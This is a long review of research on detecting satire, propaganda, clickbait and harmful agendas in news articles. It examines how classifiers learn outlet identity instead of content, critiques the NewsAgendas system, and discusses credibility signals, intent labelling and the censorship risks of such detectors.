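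Normally, training would adjust the shared part of the network to reduce both errors. Here it reduces the satire error but increases the publisher error:

new weights = old weights − η × (satire gradient − λ × publisher gradient).

A gradient measures how the error changes as the weights change, and η is the size of each step. The minus sign before λ reverses the effect of the publisher error, so the shared features become less useful for identifying the publisher. The publisher layer is still trained to identify it, which is why this is called adversarial training. A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the publisher.

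| Training | Satire F1 | Publisher F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 49.3% |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.2 | 66.0% | 39.5% |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.7 | 56.6% | 0% |
| Always naming the commonest publisher | – | 37.8% |

With the milder setting, the network became little better at naming publishers than a constant guess, and satire detection fell by half a point. With the stronger setting, satire detection fell by ten points. McHardy and colleagues conclude that satire and its publishers share some features, so the two tasks cannot be completely separated.

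They also looked at which words the network gave most weight. In one Postillon story, the ordinary network gave most weight to "dpo", while the adversarial network ignored it and gave most weight to "series of murders". In another, the adversarial network gave most weight to the joke, a proposal to let refugees' families join them only if they brought their mothers-in-law. These examples are encouraging, but there are only two, and "series of murders" is not an obvious sign of satire.

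The publisher scores are weaker evidence than they look. Satire makes up only 3% of the collection, so the scores mostly measure how well the network tells the four newspapers apart, which doesn't help it detect satire. They reveal little about whether the network had learned to recognise Der Postillon, which supplied more than half of the satire. McHardy and colleagues also don't report training a new classifier to identify publishers from the adversarial features, which would have shown whether those features still contained clues to the publisher.

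Above all, they split the articles at random, so the same publisher could appear in both training and test. A detector that no longer used outlet clues should do better on new outlets, but they did not measure this. They noticed a flaw in an earlier test by Yang and colleagues, which used new satirical sites but newspapers already seen in training. A program could pass that test by memorising the newspapers and labelling everything else satire.

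### New publishers, topics and years

A new website usually differs from old ones in several ways at once. Verhoeven and colleagues built the misinfo-general benchmark to test these differences separately. They fine-tuned DeBERTa to classify articles as reliable or unreliable according to the publisher's rating, with satire counted as unreliable. In each test they held back one kind of article from training. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, so random answers would score 0.

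| Held back from training | Familiar articles | Held-back articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Small publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
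| Other questionable publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Classifier performance fell about as much on new topics as on new publishers, and it fell more on publishers with different politics. A classifier trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers did badly at separating reliable from unreliable right-leaning ones. The pandemic didn't lower performance even though it brought many new words, presumably because publishers wrote about it much as they wrote about everything else.

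Publishers also explain part of the drop in scores on other years. Scores were higher when the training and test years shared more publishers, and 2017 was an outlier. A program trained on 2020 articles scored 0.47 on articles from 2020 and 0.45 on articles from 2022. Zhou and colleagues likewise found no clear decline when they tested a program trained on 2018 articles month by month through 2019. Dates therefore seem to matter less than outlets, at least over a few years.

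Training on many outlets helps classifiers handle new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the publisher test using only the most prolific publisher of each type for training, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles. The performance gap between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5. This suggests that Rashkin and colleagues' training data, with one website for each unreliable category, was close to the worst possible design.

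To test whether their DeBERTa classifier could be recognising publishers, Verhoeven and colleagues trained it to identify them. It scored only 0.18 and was mainly right about the most prolific publishers. They had removed duplicates, web addresses and outlets' references to themselves, which probably made the task harder. They had also kept most of DeBERTa's weights fixed, which limits how much it can memorise. Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa memorised the shuffled labels of similar websites almost perfectly, so a more flexible model may still be able to find clues to the outlet in the text.

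Average accuracy across articles also hides large differences between publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated typical accuracies of 93% for reliable centrist publishers and 7% for left-leaning satirical ones. The program misclassified most articles from these satirical publishers as reliable news. Having ten times as many training articles from a publisher almost doubled the odds of classifying its articles correctly, so accuracy is lowest for small and new sites.

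### Propaganda from new sources

Faye and colleagues tried to make a propaganda detector more robust by adding information that should depend less on the outlet. Their 2026 model is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines learned numbers with concepts people can name. It represents an article by 300 numbers based on its words and 35 more for its genre, topic and the 23 persuasion techniques. A small neural network uses these to classify the article as propaganda or reliable news.

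Faye and colleagues distrusted RoBERTa's 99.7% accuracy on this collection, which comes from an earlier experiment with familiar sources. They did not test RoBERTa on new sources, but instead compared their hybrid model with a version that used only the 300 word-based numbers. The last column is estimated from the hybrid's other two scores.

| What was new in the test | Text only, accuracy / F1 | Hybrid, accuracy / F1 | Hybrid, balanced accuracy |
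|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 79.5% / 0.89 | 78.1% / 0.88 | 52% |
| All the sources | 20.5% / 0 | 79.5% / 0.88 | 52% |
| The newspapers' political leaning | 79.5% / 0.89 | 69.9% / 0.82 | 49% |
| The newspapers' credibility rating | 20.5% / 0 | 79.5% / 0.87 | 70% |

The text-only model had apparently learned nothing, even for familiar sources. Its scores match those from giving every article the same answer, "propaganda" in two tests and "reliable" in the other two. On new sources, the additional features seem to raise accuracy by 59 percentage points, but about 79% of the test articles appear to have been propaganda, and a program that always answered "propaganda" would have an accuracy of 79.5% and an F1 of 0.89.

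The hybrid's scores on new sources imply that it correctly labelled 98% of the propaganda but only about 7% of the reliable articles. It did little more than replace a constant answer of "reliable" with a nearly constant answer of "propaganda". Faye and colleagues used the F1 for propaganda to decide when to stop training. That may have encouraged this result, because always answering "propaganda" scores well on that measure.

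The last test is more promising. The hybrid recognised roughly 86% of the propaganda and 53% of the articles from newspapers with lower credibility ratings than those in training. The persuasion techniques contributed more to its decisions than in the other tests. These results suggest that technique counts can help with unfamiliar newspapers. They do not show whether the counts help with propaganda from unfamiliar sites, because the propaganda in this test came from sites that were also in the training data.

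### When the outlet is useful evidence

Some researchers don't think learning the outlet is a mistake. In *Towards Trustworthy Deception Detection*, Glenski, Ayton and colleagues prefer to label sources because they consider a source's intent and tactics to be what makes news deceptive. This is a good reason to label propaganda by source, since propaganda may depend on a wider campaign, but a weak reason to label clickbait that way.

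Even if the outlet is good evidence, a program that has an article's web address doesn't need to infer the outlet from the wording. Zhou and colleagues point out that a platform can keep a list of questionable sites and block them. A classifier is needed only for sites that aren't on the list, and memorising outlets helps least with those sites.

Outlet ratings are also useful when a claim is too new for anyone to have checked, which is why Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) try to rate whole outlets automatically in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*. Recognising a house style could be useful in itself if a banned site reappeared under a new address, or if one campaign ran dozens of sites, as Storm-1516 did.

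The outlet gives only a starting probability for judging a particular article. Zhou and colleagues found that a Daily Mail story about the politician Roy Moore suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen was accurate and similar to coverage on highly rated sites, although it carried the site's label of "unreliable". An outlet can also change owners while researchers are collecting its articles, as happened with Infinite Unknown, which published the article about "global elitists".

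The outlet and the text should also count as separate evidence. Jose and colleagues' rereading of QProp implies that at most 62% of the sampled articles from propaganda outlets were propaganda. If a detector flagged propaganda three times as often as other articles from the same outlet, a flag would raise the probability that an article is propaganda from 62% to 83%. A detector that had only learned to recognise the outlet would flag all its articles, so the probability should stay at 62%. An editor who combined this detector's flag with the outlet's reputation would be counting the same evidence twice.

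A classifier that recognises outlets is even less useful to anyone studying how satire or propaganda is written. The words it relied on most would be typical of The Onion or Activist Post, and the researcher would have no way to know which of them were also typical of the category as a whole.

### What prompted models bring from pretraining

A language model that classifies articles from an instruction alone can't learn the quirks of a training set, because it isn't given one. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this advantage in *Truth over Tricks* by having Llama 3 rewrite articles and claims to plant misleading patterns. For example, false items had one emotional tone in training and the opposite tone in the test. BERT's average accuracy fell from 78% to 9%, far below guessing, because it kept applying the patterns it had learned after they had reversed. Prompted Llama 3 fell only from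 59% to 53%, but it was not very accurate to begin with.

However, prompted models have already been trained on text about many outlets, because pretraining uses huge amounts of text. Researchers sometimes use this deliberately. *LLMs Left, right, and center* (2024) tests whether GPT-4 can identify an outlet's political leaning from its web address alone. When the task is to judge an article, the same information can become a shortcut. Verhoeven and colleagues found that DeepSeek Reasoner relied on it. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a much smaller model, scored only 0.25 on their benchmark.

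In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) isolated the effect with models that read images. They made screenshots of six neutral articles, changed the outlet's name at the top, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer yes or no to whether this was a credible news source. The model's scores correspond to a 99.8% probability of "yes" for *The New York Times* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*. Its ranking of eight outlets was close to Media Bias/Fact Check's (correlation 0.88), though it rated the *Daily Mail* too highly. A logo without the name had a similar effect.

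The question was about the source, so a large effect of the outlet's name is partly desirable. In a more worrying second experiment, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of the same facts, one well sourced and one with warning signs, and put both under each outlet's name. The outlet affected the model's judgement about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article did. Neither an author's name nor an authority quoted in the text overrode the content in this way.

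Stronger models may rely on outlets more. In one family of models that Liao and Cao tested, the gap between the most and least trusted outlets grew about sixfold as model size rose from 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. They cite a 2026 study by Khan and colleagues in which twelve text-only models also preferred some sources to others, even when instructed to ignore the source. But an instruction reduced the effect in Liao and Cao's own tests.

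Deleting the outlet's name may not be enough, because the model may have seen the same article during pretraining, possibly with its outlet or dataset label. A better test would use articles published after the model's training data ends and show the model each one under its real outlet's name, a rival's name and an invented name. If the model's classification changes with the name, it is judging the outlet. With the invented name, the model has to rely on the article because it has never seen that name before.

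## Using the categories to judge an article's agenda

Subbiah and colleagues built their category detectors to help judge whether an article has a harmful agenda. They call an agenda harmful if the article could change readers' core beliefs, or lead people to act, in ways that seriously hurt someone. After consulting journalism professors, they chose eleven features that might reveal such an agenda: the five categories, hate speech, political bias, calls to action, positive tone, neutral tone and negative tone.

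### The NewsAgendas dataset

Four students at Columbia University read the articles, apparently one student per article. The resulting dataset, NewsAgendas, has 506 articles and 882 feature labels. The students saw each article's title and up to 1,700 characters of text (about 280 words), so they could have missed an argument that came later. They rated each article's agenda from 1 to 5 by gut reaction, then spent most of their time choosing features and copying out passages as evidence.

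| Score | Does the article advance a harmful agenda? | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitely no | 58 |
| 2 | Probably no | 124 |
| 3 | Not sure | 87 |
| 4 | Probably yes | 123 |
| 5 | Definitely yes | 69 |
| None | The student gave no score | 45 |

To train a classifier, Subbiah and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as benign and 4 or 5 as harmful. This gave 269 benign articles and 192 harmful ones, but the students had been unsure about nearly a third of the benign ones.

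The students also had to assume that every article contained some false claims, so an accurate report on a bribery scandal could get a 5 because it would be a vicious smear if it were false. The score measures how harmful an article would be if parts of it were untrue, so it means little until somebody has checked the facts. Subbiah and colleagues recommend pairing their system with fact-checking.

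Agreement was 0.78 for the harm score (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.84) and 0.53 for the features (0.35 to 0.67). These figures are uncertain because they come from only 90 articles.

### How the system works

The system has six text detectors, one for each of the five categories and one for hate speech. Each detector uses two BERT models in a design called FRESH. The first model reads the whole article and learns to predict the category. The detector then keeps only the 20% of words that had the most weight in this model. The second model makes the final prediction from those words, which the system can show to the user.

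This guarantees that the second model did not use any of the deleted words, but it doesn't explain why the first model kept the words it did or how the second combined them. The kept words are also scattered through the article, which makes them hard to compare with the sentences the students copied out. When Subbiah and colleagues measured the overlap, the detectors' words matched those sentences no better than the first 350 characters of the article did.

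A seventh detector, the sentiment program VADER, scores the emotional tone of the words and marks the article as negative if the total is below zero. Logistic regression then combines the seven yes-or-no answers into a probability that the agenda is harmful. Seven answers allow only 128 combinations, so a mildly prejudiced article and a murderous one get the same probability if their answers match.

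### Which categories are easiest to detect?

Published scores for different categories usually come from different models and datasets. Subbiah and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 2,500 positive examples of each category, which makes the scores easier to compare. The table gives the results for plain BERT, which reads the whole text. The first three columns show balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%.

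| Category | Familiar websites | New websites | NewsAgendas | Share of students' labels found | Share of flags students agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 90.5% | 61.1% | 76.9% | 46% | 48% |
| Junk science | 93.9% | 89.3% | 77.4% | 75% | 18% |
| Hate speech | 91.7% | 83.0% | 65.4% | 65% | 20% |
| Conspiracy theory | 94.2% | 74.9% | 62.7% | 60% | 21% |
| Propaganda | 91.9% | 70.4% | 77.3% | 60% | 60% |
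| Satire | 95.9% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 3% | Too few flags |

The NewsAgendas column shows how well the detectors predicted the website labels of those articles. Only the last two columns compare the detectors with the students. The values in the final column are estimates based on the published recall and intersection over union.

On familiar websites, all six detectors look excellent and satire seems the easiest category to detect. On new websites, their average score falls from 93% to 74%, as one would expect if they had partly learned to recognise outlets, and satire drops to second last. Junk science holds up best, but its detector had an easier task than the satire detector because of the overlap rule.

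Clickbait and propaganda scored higher on NewsAgendas than on new websites, possibly because Subbiah and colleagues removed the NewsAgendas articles from the training data but apparently kept other articles from the same websites. If so, the NewsAgendas column mixes outlets that appeared in the training data with outlets that did not.

The junk science result depends on very few articles. The students labelled 15 articles as junk science, but the published recall figures only make sense if the comparison used 12 of them. The detector found nine of the 12 on average, so finding one more or one fewer would change its recall by eight percentage points. It also flagged about 40 articles that the students had not labelled as junk science.

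The satire detector found fewer than two of the roughly 60 articles that students considered satirical. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that its training examples came from better-written websites than many of those in NewsAgendas. Using the website's label instead identified 61% of the satire. Website labels matched the students' labels better than BERT did for every category except hate speech. But this comparison favours the website labels, because the students had looked for those features first.

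The detectors performed about as well when restricted to a fifth of the words. On new websites, the FRESH versions averaged 75%, slightly more than plain BERT, and on NewsAgendas they averaged 66%, compared with BERT's 69%.

### From categories to an agenda

The next table shows how well different methods predicted whether a student had rated an article's agenda as harmful. The last column converts accuracy into a number of articles.

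| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correct out of 461 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "benign" | 58.4% | 50.0% | 269 |
| Website labels | 58.9% | 58.4% | 272 |
| FRESH detectors and sentiment | 59.3% | 59.3% | 273 |
| BERT detectors and sentiment | 60.1% | 60.1% | 277 |
| BERT trained directly on agendas | 63.0% | 62.2% | 290 |
| Students' own feature labels | 76.7% | 75.6% | 354 |

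The interpretable system classified about four more articles correctly than a program that always answers "benign". Its balanced accuracy shows that it learned something, since it found about 59% of the harmful articles, while the other program finds none. But it also flagged about 41% of the benign articles, so only about half of its flags were correct. If one article in 20 were harmful, only 7% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

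Subbiah and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can be almost as effective as black-box models on this task, which is fair, but mainly because neither kind is very effective. They report statistically significant differences between the three systems, but their test appears to compare repeated training runs on the same articles. With only 461 articles, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, and the two detector-based systems are less than one point apart. The black-box model may also have been at a disadvantage because it had only a few hundred rated articles to learn from. The study did not include a large language model, which might do better.

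The much better result with students' labels suggests that the features are informative and that better detectors would help. It probably overstates how much they would help, because the same student rated the agenda and then chose the features. A student who had just judged an article harmful may have been more inclined to mark it as propaganda or hate speech. A fairer test would have one reader choose the features and another rate the agenda.

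### What the weights mean

| Feature | Weight with students' labels | Weight with FRESH detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.76 | 0.61 |
| Negative sentiment | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| Propaganda | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Clickbait | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Conspiracy theory | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Satire | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Junk science | 0.22 | −0.45 |

A weight w multiplies the odds of a harmful agenda by e^w, with the other features held constant. The odds rose almost sixfold when a student marked hate speech but only 1.8-fold when the FRESH detector flagged it, as one would expect if most of the detector's flags were wrong.

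The detector's weight for junk science is negative, so a flag reduces the odds by about a third. This does not mean that junk science is harmless, because most of the articles BERT's detector flagged were not junk science according to the students, and the FRESH version did no better. Many of the flagged articles may have been ordinary pieces about food and health, which readers would seldom consider harmful. With the students' labels, the weight is slightly positive, but it is based on at most 15 articles. It would be a serious mistake to screen medical news with this system, since a flag for junk science would make a dangerous false cure look safer.

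Satire has a positive weight with the students' labels, although Subbiah and colleagues also found that satirical articles tended to have lower harm scores than articles with other labels. The two results are compatible because the weight compares a satirical article with one that has none of the seven features, such as a neutral report, which is even less likely to seem harmful.

### Doubtful labels

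Some of Subbiah and colleagues' example passages are hard to reconcile with their labels. "Could #RussianHackers have used a cloaking device to hide Wisconsin from Hillary?" is labelled "clickbait", but it is a joke about excuses for an election defeat and would fit satire at least as well. The example of a call to action is a request for donations to reach undecided voters. This may be a fundraising notice that the website adds to its articles. If so, it is weak evidence about this particular article.

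The satire example is a sarcastic remark about criminal charges against a former senator. It fits the students' definition, which requires only humour, irony or exaggeration used to criticise or amuse. But the charges were real, while satire websites such as The Onion publish invented stories. A detector trained on invented stories could easily miss sarcasm in a column about real events, which may explain some of its failures.

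Researchers normally choose clear examples to print, so the remaining labels may be no better than the printed ones. Doubtful labels also affect the agenda results, because the 76.7% figure depends on them.

### From article judgements to website ratings

Subbiah and colleagues used website labels to train article detectors. In their July 2026 study, Eldifrawi and colleagues did the reverse and used judgements of articles to rate websites. Llama 3.3 judged whether each article was factual, biased or propagandistic and whether its title was deceptive. For the first question it compared the article with evidence from a Google search. The system then calculated what share of a website's articles fell into each class, giving an article from year y the weight

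1/(year of the website's newest article − y + 1).

A short decision tree used these shares to rate the website's credibility as low, medium or high. On about 300 websites with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, it was 88% accurate with the time weights and 83% without them. On 60 websites with articles published after Llama's release, it was 92% accurate. GPT-5.5 was only 56% accurate on these 60, but it had only information from its own training to draw on, while the decision tree was trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other websites.

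The share of factual articles accounted for 57% of the tree's decisions, the share of articles without propaganda for 29%, and the two measures of titles for only 2%. Clickbait may still be related to credibility, since a tree can ignore a feature that mostly duplicates another. Media Bias/Fact Check also emphasises factual accuracy in its ratings, so a system trained to predict those ratings was likely to weight it heavily too.

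Llama's judgements of titles were nevertheless its most reliable. On 100 articles, they correlated at 0.96 with the majority view of three annotators, compared with 0.85 for its judgements of propaganda. Deciding whether a title misrepresents its article is easier than recognising propaganda, at least for a reader who has both the title and the full text.

Rating a website is easier than judging one article because errors on individual articles can cancel out. The system made no errors on websites with eight or more articles. But act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016, so the newest counted for 71% of the total. Llama misjudged that article, which moved the website's rating from medium to high. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Fox News low, but the dataset had only one article from it, which was neutral and factual, so the system rated it high. Someone judging one article's agenda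 has no other articles to offset such a mistake.

### Credibility signals

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) uses "credibility signals" to mean small pieces of information, such as bias or persuasion techniques, that a program can combine into an overall score. It reviews 175 papers and describes the research as highly fragmented.

*Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 signals, including clickbait, sensationalism and missing citations. A version of Llama 2 answered a separate question about each signal, and a statistical model combined the answers without using any true-or-false labels. This method's macro F1 averaged 0.78 across four collections of news articles, compared with 0.57 for asking Llama 2 directly whether an article contained misinformation.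 RoBERTa trained on labelled articles reached 0.89, but when the test articles came from a different collection, it fell to 0.46, while the signal-based method scored 0.75.

Breaking a judgement into smaller questions can therefore work well, which supports Subbiah and colleagues' general approach. No signal mattered much by itself. Removing the clickbait question lowered the score by 0.2% on average, and removing the question about missing citations lowered it by 1.1%.

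The method's main weakness is that it misses false articles written in a calm tone. It missed 33% of the misinformation and wrongly flagged 11% of the other articles. The false articles it caught had 7.6 signals on average, while those it missed had 0.9. A system that infers an agenda from hate speech, propaganda and angry language probably has the same weakness, because a careful writer with an agenda can avoid all three.

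### Labelling intent directly

Researchers can ask annotators to identify an article's agenda directly instead of inferring it from categories. For *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) worked with professional fact-checkers to label 1,600 articles from about 50 sources. Each article could have any number of five malicious intents. The table gives the best F1 score among 12 language models, each tested on one intent at a time.

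| Intent | Articles | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining public institutions | 321 | 0.70 |
| Undermining international organisations and alliances | 234 | 0.65 |
| Promoting stereotypes or hostility between groups | 222 | 0.61 |
| Changing political views | 197 | 0.50 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 154 | 0.74 |

Random answers would score between 0.12 and 0.28. Anti-scientific intent was the rarest and the easiest to detect, perhaps because, like junk science, it has a distinctive vocabulary. Attempts to change political views were the hardest to detect, and ordinary political commentary also tries to do this.

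Before discussing their differences, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether an article was disinformation, but only 65% of the time on its intents. According to the guidelines, an author's intention can usually only be presumed. Modzelewski and colleagues therefore treated all false or manipulative information as disinformation, even if it was an honest mistake, and all credible articles as free of malicious intent, whatever their authors hoped to achieve.

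Analysing intent helped language models recognise disinformation. The researchers had five models analyse an article's possible intents, then gave them this analysis with a warning that the text might hide malicious intent. Average F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.78 across five English datasets. The gain also appeared when the comparison prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so longer reasoning alone did not explain it.

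### Who decides what is harmful?

A platform could use an agenda detector to hide or ban articles, and Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes could censor legitimate political speech. Even a detector that matched its labels perfectly would enforce somebody's view of what is harmful. In their example, a devout Christian might consider an article denying God's existence harmful, while American society in general would treat it as a benign opinion. They also point out that an article with dubious vaccine claims may do less harm in a forum for alternative theories than where readers take it for established science.

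Their labels come from four students at one American university. Professional fact-checkers have more experience, but using them doesn't remove the problem. Modzelewski and colleagues' description of malicious intent includes portraying the European Union as an authoritarian organisation that imposes its will on others, a view some voters sincerely hold. The label applies only if the article is also false or manipulative, so critics of the European Union would have to trust the fact-checkers to separate falsehoods from opinions they dislike.

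Language models can also make more mistakes about one political side. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked three models to rate 2,302 news websites from the text of their homepages. Among websites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Newer models may differ, and a critic of NewsGuard would dispute using its ratings as the standard. But anyone who wants to use an agenda detector should at least publish its false alarms separately for each political side, which Subbiah and colleagues do not do.

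People who study or moderate misleading content say that they are the ones being censored. In July 2026, Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* reported the dismissal of one lawsuit against researchers and argued that the suit had still succeeded as censorship. According to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*, a federal judge temporarily blocked a policy that the State Department had presented as a way to fight censorship. The judge found that a coalition of researchers was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their viewpoints and their work on content moderation.

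### Explanations and human review

Subbiah and colleagues answer the censorship objection by pointing out that their system shows which features and words led it to flag an article. They also say that a person should review flagged articles, and that nobody should use the system in the real world until there has been more research.

Showing a reviewer the words behind a flag can expose obvious mistakes. In the apple cider vinegar example, the reviewer could see that the detector might have reacted to the topic. But the words cannot show whether the article's agenda is harmful, and the reviewer still has to apply somebody's definition of harm.

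Human review also works less well if a model's explanation influences the reviewer. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified news articles as left, centre or right, then reconsidered after seeing a GPT-4 label and an explanation. Only about half of the model's labels matched the publisher's political rating, but people became more confident whether or not the label matched that rating. With detailed explanations, their agreement with the model rose from 59% to 75%, and the odds that they would change their answer were about three times as high as with brief ones.

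Everyone in the experiment received an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from reading the article twice. A publisher's rating can also be wrong for a particular article, so some people may have been right to follow the model. A list of words from FRESH is probably less persuasive than a fluent paragraph. Still, a reviewer who sees the flag first is not an independent check on it. Reviewers could avoid this by recording their own judgement before seeing the system's answer.

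The advice against real-world use is the strongest of the three replies, since about half of the system's flags were wrong even in a dataset where 42% of the articles were harmful. But others can ignore that advice, and Subbiah and colleagues have published their code and data.

A less risky use is to show readers the features and leave the judgement to them. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that detects an article's framing, genre, persuasion techniques, subjectivity and signs of machine-generated text, and marks where in the text it found them. The paper compares the result to a nutrition label. *Skeptik*, a browser extension by Fan, Lei and colleagues (2025), highlights sentences that may contain logical fallacies and introduces each warning with "This may be an example of". If either tool makes a mistake, the article stays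 online and the reader can disagree. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many readers would accept a mistaken explanation anyway, so the detectors need to be accurate even when the warnings are cautiously worded.
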